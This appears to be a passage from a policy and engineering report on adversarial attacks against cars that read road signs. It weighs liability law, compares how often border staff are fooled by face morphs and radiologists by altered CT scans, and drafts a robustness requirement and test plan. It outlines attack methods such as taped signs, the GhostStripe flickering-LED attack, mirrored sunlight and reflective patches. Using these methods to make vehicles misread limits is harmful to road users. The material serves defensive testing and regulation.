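Unlike the ISO standards, which are voluntary, UN Regulation 155 is binding, and it has applied to all new cars in the European Union since July 2024. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cyber risks before it can get a vehicle type approved, and it must report to the authorities at least once a year on the attacks it has seen. An annex lists threats that the manufacturer has to consider, most of which concern servers, software updates, radio links and access to the vehicle's network. The closest entry to a taped sign is manipulation of the information a sensor collects,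 but its example is a magnet held against a gearbox sensor. Another entry covers spoofed messages, such as fake satellite navigation signals. Neither entry mentions road signs or clearly excludes them.

A report about an altered sign can therefore pass back and forth between the safety and security teams. The safety team can say it is a security matter because somebody altered the sign deliberately, and the security team can answer that nobody touched the car. The teams can resolve this by asking whether the same sign could have occurred without an attacker.

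| Condition of the sign | Could it arise without an attacker? | Where the finding belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Fallen, covered or missing | Yes: storms, snow, branches | ISO 21448 |
| Rust or dirt that makes a 3 look like an 8 | Yes | ISO 21448 |
| Strip of tape on the 3 | Something close to it could | Both |
| Well-made board with the wrong number | Yes, if a road crew makes a mistake | ISO 21448 |
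| Stickers that software has tuned to one camera | Hardly ever | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 |
| Sign flashed on a roadside screen for half a second | Hardly ever | ISO/SAE 21434 and Regulation 155 |

If the condition can arise by accident, ISO 21448 applies regardless of who caused it, because the car cannot distinguish deliberate causes from accidental ones. The security analysis then covers an attacker's ability to make the condition more frequent and choose where it occurs. The findings that could fall outside both standards are in the bottom two rows, because the alteration will not arise by accident and the attacker never touches the car. A manufacturer can close this gap by making its security team responsible in advance for every deliberate input to a sensor.

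Almost everything that misleads careful people belongs in the upper part of the table, because wear, bad repainting or a careless road crew could also produce a number that a person would misread. That a person would have been fooled too is therefore a decent argument for moving a finding from the security team's list to the safety team's. To take it off both lists, the manufacturer has to show that the car's behaviour after the misreading creates no unreasonable risk.

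In the United States, the distinction between a safety defect and a security vulnerability matters less for recalls, because federal law requires manufacturers to remedy defects that pose an unreasonable risk to safety. A weakness that only an attacker would exploit can be such a defect. In 2015, Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles after two security researchers took control of a Jeep over the internet.

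### Whether tricking a car counts as hacking it

The legal position of the person with the tape is less clear than one might expect. *Is Tricking a Robot Hacking*, by the law professor Ryan Calo and four colleagues, three of whom had worked on the stop sign stickers, applies the American anti-hacking statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, to the founder who defaces his competitor's stop signs. The Act punishes, among other things, anyone who knowingly transmits information to a protected computer and so intentionally damages it without authorisation.

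A prosecutor could argue that the defaced sign transmits information to the car and endangers the public. Courts have read the Act broadly where public safety was at stake, and in *United States v. Mitra* the court applied it to a radio signal that jammed a police dispatch system. The Act would almost certainly apply if the founder had caused the same crash by breaking into the cars' software. The defence could answer that he bypassed no security measure and that small changes to the visible world are not a transmission of code. In *United States v. Kane*, a gambler found a sequence of buttons that made a poker machine declare him the winner, and the court refused to treat this as hacking. Calo and colleagues find the two arguments about equally strong.

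If defacing a sign to fool a car counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, wearing makeup that defeats a face recognition camera at an airport might count too. The Act also punishes attempts, so a court would have to decide whether someone who alters a stop sign has tried to attack every passing car, including those with a human driver. Researchers who test cars with altered signs could also face prosecution, because the Act has no exception for research. In 2022 the Justice Department told its prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research. This reduces the risk, but a later administration can withdraw the policy.

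If tricking is not hacking, manufacturers may have too little reason to prevent it. The Act creates no liability for designing a vulnerable product. The pressure to secure products comes from the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, which has brought cases against companies with poor security. Calo and colleagues argue that failing to anticipate tricks is as irresponsible as inadequate security, and that the Commission could treat it as an unfair practice without deciding whether tricking is hacking. They leave open how easily a system must be fooled before the practice counts as unfair. Such a case would be weak if careful people would make the same mistake, unless the company had ignored other information its cars already carried.

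### The Florida convictions

Vandals can be prosecuted under ordinary criminal law without any theory of hacking, as the Florida crash shows. Police charged three people with manslaughter and grand theft, saying they had stolen nearly two dozen signs in the area and taken down the stop sign. The three admitted taking about 20 road signs, according to the Los Angeles Times, and in 1997 a jury convicted each of them on three counts of manslaughter.

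The Florida District Court of Appeal reversed the manslaughter convictions four years later and ordered new trials. In *Baillie v. State* (2001), the judges called the case "extremely close" and held that the prosecutor's closing remarks were a fundamental error, although the defence had not objected at the time. The second defendant's ruling, *Cole v. State* (2001), has almost identical wording, and both rulings rely on the third defendant's case, *Miller v. State*. One of the three judges dissented in part. The case now appears in the National Registry of Exonerations.

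The reversal does not mean that removing a sign cannot be manslaughter. The court rejected the defendants' argument that the trial judge should have acquitted them of that charge without sending it to the jury. But it remained in doubt whether these three people had caused these deaths. This will often be hard to prove when a sign has been altered, because vandals work unseen and a sign can fall over by itself.

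When tape misleads only cameras, blame also depends on what the person who applied it knew. Someone who pulls out a stop sign can hardly claim not to know what it is for, but a teenager who tapes a 3 as a joke may not know that some cars will speed up. In England and Wales, the Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to interfere with a traffic sign where the danger would be obvious to a reasonable person. Tape that leaves the number readable would look harmless to most reasonable people, but the court must also consider what the accused knew, so an attacker who had read McAfee's report would not have that excuse. Tape that also makes people misread the sign is easier to prosecute, because anyone can see that an 85 on a residential street is dangerous.

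### Who pays when a vandal and a defect combine

The manufacturer may have to compensate the injured even if the vandal is convicted. The European Union's new product liability directive (2024/2853) covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older ones. Under both, an injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The new directive expressly treats software as a product.

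Under the new directive, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person is not reduced when a defect and the act or omission of a third party, such as a vandal, together cause the damage. The 1985 directive has the same rule, but the introductory text of the new one makes clear that it covers a third party who exploits a cybersecurity weakness. The manufacturer may be able to recover money from the vandal afterwards, if the vandal is identified.

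So in Europe, a manufacturer cannot defend a defective car by showing that somebody tampered with the sign. It has to argue that the car was not defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider, among other things, the product's foreseeable use and the safety requirements that apply, including those on cybersecurity. The manufacturer could argue that the public isn't entitled to expect a camera to read a number that careful people cannot read. This is probably its best use of the human comparison in a European court. The injured person would answer that the public expects a car not to accelerate to 85 between rows of houses, whatever the sign looks like.

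The manufacturer could also argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That has been hard to argue about tape on a speed sign since February 2020. The manufacturer also cannot avoid liability by showing that the car was safe when sold if the danger comes from its failure to supply a software update needed to keep the car safe. The new directive will not cover the older cars whose cameras Tesla reportedly decided not to fix, but the same decision about a car sold in 2027 would carry a greater legal risk.

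With driver assistance, the compensation a manufacturer owes depends on who is hurt. If the driver ignored the false 85 on the display and is injured, a court may reduce the compensation because of the driver's fault. If a pedestrian is hit, the driver's failure to brake counts as a third party's omission, so the manufacturer of a defective car still owes the pedestrian the full amount.

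## Passport photographs and medical scans that deceive experts as well

Manufacturers who say that people would also have misread a sign have rarely measured how often people do. Researchers have measured how often trained staff are deceived by passport photographs and medical scans, and found that they are easy to deceive. Passport offices, border agencies and hospitals therefore face the question Mobileye raised about road signs, which is whether software is excused if an expert would have made the same mistake.

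### How one photograph can match two people

A face morph is a photograph that blends the faces of two people. If one of them submits it with a passport application and the agency accepts it, both may be able to travel on the passport. The passport itself is genuine, so checking its watermarks and inks won't reveal the fraud. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), a guide from NIST, explains why morphs can fool both people and software.

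Face recognition software gives two photographs a similarity score and accepts them as the same person if the score is above a threshold. The threshold has to allow for ageing, because a passport photograph can be ten years old. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two photographs of the same person score 90 if taken at the same time and 60 if taken ten years apart, that photographs of two strangers score 20, and that the threshold is 50. A morph that blends photographs of two people and scores 65 against each of them passes for both. Raising the threshold to 70 would stop the morph, but it would also reject an honest traveller with a ten-year-old photograph.

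People readily spot a blend of two faces they know, but border officers usually check strangers, and a blend of two unfamiliar faces looks to them like another real person.

### How often people accept a morph

Robertson, Kramer and Burton (2017), in *Fraudulent ID using face morphs*, asked 28 students to play a passport officer and decide whether a traveller's face matched a passport photograph. The students weren't told that some photographs were morphs, and they accepted equal blends of two people 68% of the time. A second group of 42 students saw examples of morphs beforehand and could answer "match", "mismatch" or "morph". They accepted only 21%, but individual students spotted anywhere from 14% to 100% of the morphs. The researchers also stored morphs on a Samsung phone that unlocked by face recognition, and it accepted 27%.

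Kramer, Mireku and colleagues (2019), in *Face morphing attacks*, suspected that the warning had worked because those morphs had visible flaws. When they made better morphs, the benefit of training largely disappeared. In a training exercise that showed one morph and one real photograph, people picked the morph 51% of the time, about what guessing would achieve, compared with 89% in the earlier research.

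They then ran the test in person instead of on a screen. Forty-seven students approached 1,410 people on a university campus, showed each one a small photograph and asked whether it showed the student.

| Test | Accepted a genuine photograph | Accepted a morph | Accepted someone else's photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robertson and colleagues, no warning | 91% | 68% | 8% |
| Robertson and colleagues, smartphone | 92% | 27% | 0% |
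| Kramer and colleagues, face to face | 83% | 49% | 16% |

Only 15 of the 470 people who saw a morph mentioned anything like computer manipulation. After reading a sheet of tips, people still could not reliably tell morphs from genuine photographs. Of those who had seen a morph, 64% correctly identified it, but 36% of those who had seen a genuine photograph also called it a morph.

The 49% average also combines very different results. Some students' morphs fooled nobody and others fooled everyone, and in most pairs one person could use the shared photograph much more successfully than the other. Similarly, an average for "altered signs" would be a poor guide to whether people misread the particular sign in dispute.

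The participants in these experiments were mostly students, and professionals might do better. Godage, Løvåsdal and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Human Observer Ability in Morphing Attack Detection*, tested 469 people from more than 40 countries, mainly government staff such as border guards, passport case handlers and document examiners. Each saw a trusted photograph beside a suspect one and had to say whether the suspect one was a morph. The score was the average of the percentage of morphs caught and the percentage of genuine photographs accepted, so guessing would earn 50%. The professionals averaged 64%, and a comparison group of 103 students averaged 57%. Specialists in comparing faces reached 73%. When 410 of the professionals judged photographs without a trusted one for comparison, the average fell to 59%.

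Longer training in comparing faces or examining documents made no significant difference. Practice on the task itself seemed to help. Average accuracy rose from 58% in the first hundred pairs to 69% in the last, although the participants also saw their scores along the way. The test differed from a border check because 384 of the 400 pairs included a morph. An officer who meets one morph among thousands of honest travellers has much less reason to look for it.

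### What NIST measured and what it advises

Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* (2026) describes a talk in which Mei Ngan of NIST showed that leading developers' face recognition programs make far fewer errors on ordinary photographs than they did seven years ago, but that their vulnerability to morphs has hardly changed. NIST measures this vulnerability as the share of morphs that a program matches to both people in them.

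NIST also tests programs that detect morphs, and reports the share of morphs each program misses and the share of genuine photographs it wrongly flags. According to slides by NIST (2022), the four detectors listed in September 2019 missed all 323 manually made morphs when set to flag 1% of genuine photographs. Biometric Update reports that one of the leading detectors now catches about 72% of morphs at the same false alarm rate. The two results may rest on different morphs, so they do not measure the improvement exactly, but detectors have clearly improved a great deal.

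Whether 72% is good enough depends on how rare morphs are. If an agency receives 10,000 photographs and 10 are morphs, this detector flags about 7 morphs and 100 genuine photographs. About 14 of every 15 flagged applicants are honest, but staff have to investigate every flagged case. Ngan and Grother therefore advise agencies to choose the detector's threshold by weighing the risk of fraud against the number of cases their staff can review. Nobody knows how common morphs are, and the known cases were found through ordinary border and immigration work.

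Ngan and Grother distinguish detectors that examine only the suspect photograph from detectors that compare it with a second, trusted one. Single-photograph detectors often do very badly on kinds of morph missing from their training data. Detectors with a trusted photograph are more consistent because they can compare the identity in the two pictures instead of relying on traces left by one morphing tool. Godage and colleagues found that one such detector caught every morph in their test and wrongly flagged about 4% to 6% of genuine photographs. Another detector flagged everything as a morph and scored 50%, below the human average.

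When a detector flags a photograph, the guide suggests checking other evidence, such as earlier photographs of the applicant or the fingerprints stored in some passports. If doubts remain, the agency can reject the photograph and require a new one taken under its control.

Ngan and Grother regard stopping applicants from submitting morphs as one of the most effective defences. If an official photographs the applicant in person, the applicant has no opportunity to submit a blended photograph. Applicants have to travel for this, but agencies can reduce the distance by authorising trained photographers in town halls or post offices. A booth that sends its pictures straight to the agency is another option, but it is less trusted because someone could hold a picture up to the camera. The guide suggests that border gates might skip morph detection for passports from countries known to take photographs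 live, which would spare travellers false alarms.

Godage and colleagues noted in 2022 that many countries still let applicants supply their own photographs, and the 2025 guide is advice that no agency has to follow. NIST and the researchers treated the officers' errors as a reason not to rely on officers alone, and neither argued that software may accept morphs because officers do.

### Tumours added to and removed from CT scans

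Yisroel Mirsky, who also worked on the phantom road signs, led a study that used machine learning to add lung cancer to CT scans or remove it (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019, *CT-GAN*). The team asked three radiologists, with two, five and seven years of experience, to diagnose the patients. A cancer screening program that had won a million-dollar competition in 2017 examined the same scans.

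In the first round, the radiologists did not know the purpose of the experiment. They diagnosed 80 scans, of which 20 were untouched, 30 had tumours added and 30 had real tumours removed. They spent about ten minutes on each scan, far longer than a driver has to look at a sign. They were right in 59 of 60 diagnoses on the untouched scans, so a lack of skill cannot explain their results on the altered ones. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them 20 more scans, of which five were healthy, five were cancerous, five had a tumour added and five had a tumour removed.

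| Radiologists' errors | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosed cancer that the researchers had added | 99% | 60% |
| Missed cancer that the researchers had removed | 94% | 87% |

Mirsky and colleagues also give 70% and 90% for the period after the warning. Those figures appear to be averages over the three radiologists and the screening program, with the program counted as fooled every time:

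- added cancer: (3 × 60 + 100) / 4 = 70%
- removed cancer: (3 × 87 + 100) / 4 ≈ 90%

The published counts differ slightly from the summary. In the counts, radiologists missed removed cancer in 81 of 90 diagnoses (90%) before the warning. The program found cancer in 4 of the 30 patients whose tumours the researchers had removed, although according to the text it was wrong about every altered patient. The small size of the second round matters more than these differences. The 60% there is 9 of 15 diagnoses, and even if the diagnoses were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 32% to 84%.

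A warning helped the radiologists doubt tumours they could see, but did little to help them notice when one had been removed. They also mistook some real tumours for fakes. The errors would have affected patients' care, because the radiologists judged that about a third of the patients whose scans had cancer added needed surgery or a biopsy immediately.

In one sense the radiologists perceived the scan correctly, since it showed a tumour and they saw it, just as a driver who reads a well-made forged 85 has read the number correctly. But Mirsky and colleagues judged their answers against the patient's health, not the contents of the picture, so they counted both a fooled radiologist and a fooled program as successes for the attacker. They did not excuse the software because the doctors made the same mistake.

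To detect tampering, the researchers recommended digital signatures, which do not depend on anyone spotting the change by eye. The scanner would use a secret key to compute a code from each scan and attach it to the file. If anyone changes the file afterwards, the code no longer matches, and the radiologist's viewing software can raise an alarm. The signature proves only that the file has not changed since the scanner signed it. The standard file format for medical images already allowed signatures and some suppliers offered them, but the researchers had never seen a hospital system use them. They also recommended encrypting scans as they travel across the hospital network. A supplier with more than 2,000 installations told them that its hospitals did not do so because it was "not common practice".

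### Later studies of synthetic scans

Most later studies test whether radiologists can tell an artificial image from a real one, not whether the artificial image leads them to a wrong diagnosis. *The Other Side of the Stethoscope* describes a 2025 experiment by Tordjman and colleagues in which 17 radiologists from 12 hospitals identified 41% of the synthetic chest X-rays without prompting and 75% once they knew that some were synthetic. In *MAM-E*, a radiologist with 30 years of experience did no better than chance at separating real mammograms from synthetic ones. *Generative adversarial networks-based Image-to-Image translation allows tumor consistency prediction* reports that two neuroradiologists labelled 19% of synthetic brain scans and 17% of real ones as synthetic.

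A radiologist can fail to notice that a scan is fake and still diagnose it correctly, just as a driver can overlook the tape on a sign and still read 35. In *Deep generative model of the distal tibial classic metaphyseal lesion in infants*, three radiologists judged whether each of 200 X-rays of infants' legs, half of them synthetic, showed a particular fracture. They were right 92% of the time, although they could not reliably tell which images were synthetic. Mirsky's altered scans were dangerous because they misrepresented the patient's condition, not merely because they were artificial.

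*Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* distinguishes a program's misreading of a real image from a fake image that the program may read correctly. Improving the program addresses misreadings, but a fake image calls for checking its source.

### What carries over to road signs

Experts in both fields were fooled, and much of the recommended remedy lay outside the recognition software. A carmaker could argue by analogy that road authorities should protect their signs, and that carmakers should not have to build cameras that detect every forgery. This argument is reasonable for forgeries that would convince a careful person, but much weaker for signs that only a machine would misread.

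NIST and Mirsky's team addressed their advice largely to the organisations that rely on the pictures. Passport agencies can change how they collect photographs, and hospitals can change how they store scans. A carmaker that lets a sign set the cruise control's speed also relies on a picture, so it has to consider what happens when the picture is false. It can't replace the sign, but it can keep the car from speeding up based on one reading. The car can compare the sign with a stored limit, much as an examiner can compare a suspect passport photograph with a trusted one. Neither comparison depends on traces of a particular forgery. The car can also hold its current speed until the limit is confirmed, much as a passport agency can ask an applicant to come in for a new photograph.

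Road signs are much harder to authenticate than passport photographs or medical scans. A passport agency can decide who takes the photograph, and a hospital owns the scanner and the network, so each can protect an image from the moment it is taken. A road sign stands in public for years, where anyone can alter it. A machine-readable code on the sign might help, but cars would still have to read existing signs that lack one.

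The human error rates don't carry over to road signs either. Matching strangers' faces is difficult even when nobody is cheating. In the face-to-face test, people rejected 17% of genuine photographs and accepted 16% of photographs of someone else. Drivers presumably read clean speed limit signs far more accurately than that, so the 49% acceptance rate for morphs can't be used to estimate how many drivers would read 85 on a 35 sign altered with tape.

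Passport control and radiology also have no equivalent of an attentive driver. A radiologist has no second view of the lungs unless someone orders another test, so the manufacturer's argument about driver assistance is stronger on the road than it would be in a hospital. A car that carries only passengers is more like an automatic passport gate, except that the gate can send a traveller whose identity is in doubt to an officer while everyone waits.

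## Writing a robustness requirement and testing against it

A border officer can deal with doubtful photographs one at a time, but a vehicle regulator has to decide in advance what every car must do about a doubtful sign and turn that decision into a test a car can pass or fail. The rules in force in October 2026 check how well cars read ordinary signs and barely cover altered ones.

### What the current rules require

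Every new car, van, lorry and bus in the European Union needs intelligent speed assistance from 7 July 2024 (European Commission, 2021). *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), amended in 2023, sets the technical requirements. The regulation's reference answer is the "applicable speed limit", which it defines as the "maximum permitted legal driving speed" for the road and the type of vehicle.

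A car has to pass two sign-reading tests. In one, an official testing body chooses at least three different speed limit signs whose positions are not in the car's map. The car must display the number on each sign no later than two seconds after passing it. In the other, the car drives 400 km on public roads and must have the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road.

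On the long drive, a stretch of road counts as correct if the car's reading matches either the legal limit or the entry for the sign in the European Commission's *Catalogue of road signs* (2021), which lists the expected reading of each country's signs for each class of vehicle. If the sign and the legal limit disagree, either reading counts.

Both tests use only signs "showing no significant damage", and the regulation lists vandalism as an example of damage. A manufacturer can therefore argue that nobody has to test its car on a taped sign. A critic can reply that the exclusion covers only damage that "materially affects" how a sign looks, and that many people overlooked McAfee's tape. The regulation also requires manufacturers to design the system to "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", and real roads have vandalised signs. It does not specify who judges whether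 damage is significant, though that judgement is the closest its sign-reading rules come to involving a human observer.

Three signs also provide very little evidence. A car that reads all three correctly could still have a failure rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence, because 1 − 0.05^(1/3) = 0.63. The manufacturer must also document how the car handles the other numerical signs in the catalogue, so the regulator does not rely on those three alone.

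Euro NCAP's ratings are voluntary, but carmakers compete for them. Its *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (version 1.2, July 2026) tests cars over at least 2,000 km in three to five countries, using the legal speed limit as the correct answer. Cars earn points for showing the correct limit over more than 80% of the distance and for identifying 80% of the changes, less a tolerance of 10%. ETSC, in *Euro NCAP* (2026), welcomed the move from test tracks to real roads.

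These thresholds apply "assuming perfect ground truth", meaning that the testers' record of the limits has no errors. What Car?'s *2026 car safety update* reports that testers get close to this by combining map data with satellite positioning accurate to 2 cm. At least 60% of the test driving in each country is on highways, and at most 10% is on urban roads. A car that displayed a limit of 85 along one kilometre of residential street would lose 0.05% of its distance score.

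The Euro NCAP protocol also awards eight points for cruise control that follows the detected limit. After adopting a higher limit, the system "shall start increasing the vehicle speed" when traffic allows. Manufacturers may require the driver to confirm the new limit first, which neither adds nor loses points. The protocol does not compare the car with a human reader.

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, where appropriate, against adversarial examples, which it describes as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Like the broad definition that McAfee used, this wording leaves open who decides what counts as a mistake.

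Article 15 also doesn't apply directly to cars. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, only a few of the Act's articles apply to high-risk AI in products such as motor vehicles, and Article 15 is not among them. The Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when writing certain vehicle rules about AI safety components. The amendment also narrowed what counts as a safety component. Its introductory text excludes systems intended solely for purposes such as user assistance or convenience, and the provider determines the intended purpose. A carmaker could put sign-reading cruise control in that category. It would have more trouble doing so with speed assistance, which exists to prevent speeding, even though both may use the same camera.

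ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, is a voluntary specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles and supplements ISO 21448. It describes how a company should derive safety requirements for its AI and gather evidence that it has met them. It sets no pass mark for reading signs, and a company that wants to compare its camera with people has to design the comparison itself.

The last document, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), provides a shared vocabulary by classifying attacks and defences. NIST published the final version in March 2025. The January 2024 edition it replaced explained that an attack on an image has to be too small for a person to notice, so that people still recognise the original class. That description fits changes to pixels better than it fits tape. The taxonomy is useful for naming an attack in a requirement, but it is not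 a test that a car can pass or fail.

### Three ways to count a failure

Suppose researchers alter 100 signs on roads with a limit of 35 mph. A car's camera misreads 40 of them as higher limits, and careful observers misread 10 of those 40. The car displays the wrong number all 40 times, but a map check stops it from speeding up at 25 of those signs, so it speeds up at the other 15. A regulator could count this car's failures in three ways.

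| Rule | What counts as a failure | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Shared-error rule | A misreading that careful observers do not share | 30 |
| Legal-limit rule | Any misreading of the true limit | 40 |
| Behaviour rule | Speeding up, whatever the car read | 15 |

The shared-error rule rewards a manufacturer for making its camera read signs as people do. The best argument for it is that a camera supplier has only the sign to work with. But the count depends on the reading test as much as on the car. If the manufacturer ran that test with dim film and half-second glimpses, observers might misread 25 of the 40 signs instead of 10, and the count would fall from 30 to 15 without any change to the car. A regulator that chose this rule would have to run the reading test itself, with perhaps 60 readers for every altered sign. The rule would also allow a car to accelerate at all 10 of the signs that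 fooled people.

The best reason to adopt the legal-limit rule is that a car doing 85 endangers pedestrians whatever the sign looked like. But the rule rewards accurate maps, so a manufacturer could bring its failure count down to zero on mapped roads by ignoring signs altogether. Its cars would then miss a temporary 25 limit where a road crew is working beside the traffic. The EU guards against this well by testing with signs that are missing from the map. The rule also holds a car responsible for being fooled by a convincing forgery on an unmapped road, where neither the camera nor the software may have had any way to find the true limit. Testers also need a reliable record of every limit on the route.

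The behaviour rule leaves the choice of technology to the manufacturer and measures what endangers people. Of the three rules, it is also the closest to how the law judges drivers. The car in the example could reach a score of zero by asking the driver to confirm every speed increase, but drivers who press the button out of habit would still reach 85. A manufacturer could also switch the function off on difficult roads, or program the car never to speed up for a new sign. Because the rule does not cover readings, a regulator would learn nothing about a camera that misreads a third of altered signs until some other function started to use it. Testing is also expensive because it requires a complete car and a closed road, while a camera's software can read thousands of recorded pictures overnight.

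### A draft requirement

Each of these rules has a weakness that another one covers, so a regulator could combine them. The draft below applies to any vehicle that reads road signs to display the speed limit or set its speed.

1. If careful observers read a sign correctly, the system must report the same number or report that it has no reading. It may report no reading for at most one in ten such signs.
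2. The system must compare every new limit with the other information it has, such as a stored limit, earlier signs and the type of road. If they conflict, it must treat the new limit as unconfirmed.
3. The vehicle must not speed up because of an unconfirmed limit. It must slow down for an unconfirmed lower limit, but no more sharply than it would for an ordinary sign.
4. The vehicle must save a picture of any sign that causes a conflict, with the location, the reading and the stored limit. The manufacturer must send these records to the road authority.

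Clause 1 rules out the argument about human error wherever people would have read the sign correctly. Without the cap of one in ten, a camera could avoid every error by never reporting a number. The cap is demanding, since the construction-zone system described earlier missed 18 of 39 signs, and the best car in Thatcham's test showed the right limit at 90% of changes.

Clause 2 could conflict with the EU test, which uses signs that differ from those on the car's map. A car that rejected every sign that didn't match its map would fail that test. A car can satisfy both if it displays the number on the sign but doesn't accelerate until something confirms it, since the EU test checks the display. Clause 2 also lets a manufacturer leave out the map and have the car compare a sign with the houses along the road instead, as long as the manufacturer shows that the check works.

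Manufacturers could fairly object that clause 3 makes cars slow to respond when a limit really has gone up. The loss is small. If an authority raises a limit from 35 to 45 mph and the car holds 35 for two miles before it finds confirmation, the journey takes

2 / 35 − 2 / 45 = 0.0127 hours, or about 46 seconds

longer. A driver can avoid even that by accepting the new limit or pressing the accelerator, though a driverless car might irritate the traffic behind it.

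The more serious objection is that an attacker could exploit the part about lower limits. A forged 10 on a motorway would slow every car that obeyed it and endanger the vehicles behind. Gentle braking reduces this risk but does not remove it. On a road where a 10 is as implausible as an 85 on a residential street, a better response would be to stay with the traffic, warn the driver and look for the next sign. A regulator would have to decide how implausible a low number must be before a car may disregard it, and roadworks make that difficult because they can bring genuine low limits to fast roads.

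The record under Clause 4 should describe the sign and leave out the driver's speed, because the European Commission bars speed assistance systems from keeping or transmitting more data about individual speeding incidents than they need. Manufacturers already send regulators statistics on how often drivers override the displayed limit, but those figures don't show whether the driver was speeding or the camera was wrong.

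A channel for the reports may already exist. Euro NCAP gives points to cars that automatically send warnings about hazards, such as construction zones or objects on the road, to a shared European data service. Euro NCAP does not list altered signs among these hazards, but it could add them.

### A group of signs for each cell

A test should cover all four cells of the table of machine and human readings at the beginning. A tester can choose signs that people read correctly or misread, but has to run the test to find out how the car reads them. The groups below are therefore named after the result the tester is looking for or trying to provoke.

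| Group | Signs | The car fails if it |
|---|---|---|
| No misreading | Clean and ordinarily worn signs, half of them missing from the car's map or different in it | Reports a wrong number |
| Machine-only misreading | Altered signs that careful observers read correctly | Reports a wrong number |
| Human-only misreading | Altered or forged signs that careful observers misread, on roads with a correct stored limit | Adopts the false limit as its target speed |
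| Shared misreading | The same signs on roads with no stored limit | Speeds up without confirmation, or saves no record |

In the last group, a car may read 85 without failing, because careful observers also read 85. It fails only if it acts on the number or does not record the conflict. In the human-only group, the car has the correct limit available, so adopting the false one is a failure.

To sort the signs, a tester needs to run the reading test described earlier, with 60 drivers for each altered sign. Drivers misread even clean signs sometimes, so a sign could count as readable if at least 57 of the 60 report the right number, though the true error rate might still be as high as 12%. A sign could count as misread if more than half report the same wrong number. Some signs will meet neither standard, and a tester could use them to judge the car's behaviour but not its reading.

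For the machine-only group, testers can use published attacks. Gupta and Passerone describe one in which researchers reflected sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign with a round mirror, and the classifier labeled it as 80 km/h. Another, called GhostStripe, uses light-emitting diodes that flicker too fast for people to see. Many cameras record an image row by row, so the flicker leaves stripes across the picture. A third uses patches that reflect a car's headlights at night and are hard to notice by day.

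These attacks may mislead people as well as machines. A patch that shines in the headlights also shines at the driver, and a bright reflection can make digits hard for anyone to read. Human observers therefore have to see the sign in the same light as the camera, which for the patches means at night from the driver's seat. Only GhostStripe is designed to be invisible to people, and the claim that people can't see it comes from its developers.

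### How many passes

The calculation used earlier for human readers also works for cars, so 299 passes without a failure show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%. A limit of 0.1% requires 2,995 such passes.

With 299 passes in each of the four groups, the car makes 1,196 passes in all. If the test allows no failures, good cars often fail it. Suppose a car's true failure rate is 0.1%, a tenth of what the requirement allows. The table gives its chance of passing the test if the tester allows some failures and adds enough passes to keep 95% confidence.

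| Failures permitted in each group | Passes needed in each group | Chance of passing one group | Chance of passing all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 74% | 30% |
| 1 | 473 | 92% | 71% |
| 2 | 628 | 97% | 90% |

A regulator that allows no failures would therefore reject this good car 70% of the time. Allowing two failures requires 1,316 extra passes, which is probably worth it as long as the manufacturer has to explain every failure.

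The passes also have to be independent, which is expensive because it requires many different signs. Driving past the same sign 299 times mostly shows how the car handles that sign. If a car always responds to a given sign in the same way, 30 signs with ten passes each provide only 30 trials, and even with no failures the failure rate could still be 9.5%. With 299 different altered signs in the machine-only group and another 299 split between the two groups that people misread, the reading test needs 35,880 readings at 60 per sign. If each driver reads ten signs, that takes 3,588 drivers. Paying each the $2 that Zhang and colleagues paid would cost about $7,200, far less than making 598 signs and driving a car past them.

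A testing body could reduce that cost by filming the signs, feeding the footage to the car's software, and doing real drives for only a smaller sample. It should say which results came from footage, because this method bypasses the lens and sensor of the car's camera, and some attacks, such as GhostStripe, depend on how the sensor records light.

### Random alterations and an attacker who searches

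The 1% limit applies to signs drawn at random from some collection of alterations. In the notation used earlier for robustness, a random test estimates an average over the permitted changes, while an attacker looks for the maximum.

Suppose that one random alteration in 200 fools a particular car, a rate of 0.5%. The car meets the 1% requirement. An attacker with the same model of car and a box of stickers can try one alteration after another, and the chance of finding at least one that works is

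1 − 0.995ᵏ

after k attempts. That is 39% after 100 attempts and more than 99% after 1,000. Once the attacker has found it, the relevant failure rate is the rate for that alteration, which may be close to 100%, at every sign where somebody copies it.

Real attackers do much better than random stickers because they design their attacks. McAfee's stop-sign classifier would have passed a certification test that used only random stickers, perhaps reading all 299 signs correctly, even though designed stickers fooled it.

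A test plan therefore needs a second part, in which a skilled team tries to make the car fail. The regulator should set limits on the team's time and access in advance and publish them, for example 20 working days with a car of the same model and no access to its software. The result is a statement such as "the team found no alteration that made the car speed up in 20 days". It cannot be converted into a percentage, and a better team or longer search might have succeeded. This is unsatisfying for a regulator who wants a number, but the number from random testing would measure something else.

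If the team finds a failure, the manufacturer should correct it and the team should search again from the start. Repeating the old attack is not enough, because a manufacturer can train the software to recognise one pattern of stickers and leave it just as vulnerable to others. For the same reason, the testing body should keep its altered signs secret and use new ones for each car.

### Repairing and reporting signs

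Some of the risk is easier to reduce at the roadside. A road authority that repairs altered signs quickly protects every vehicle, including old cars that new rules won't cover.

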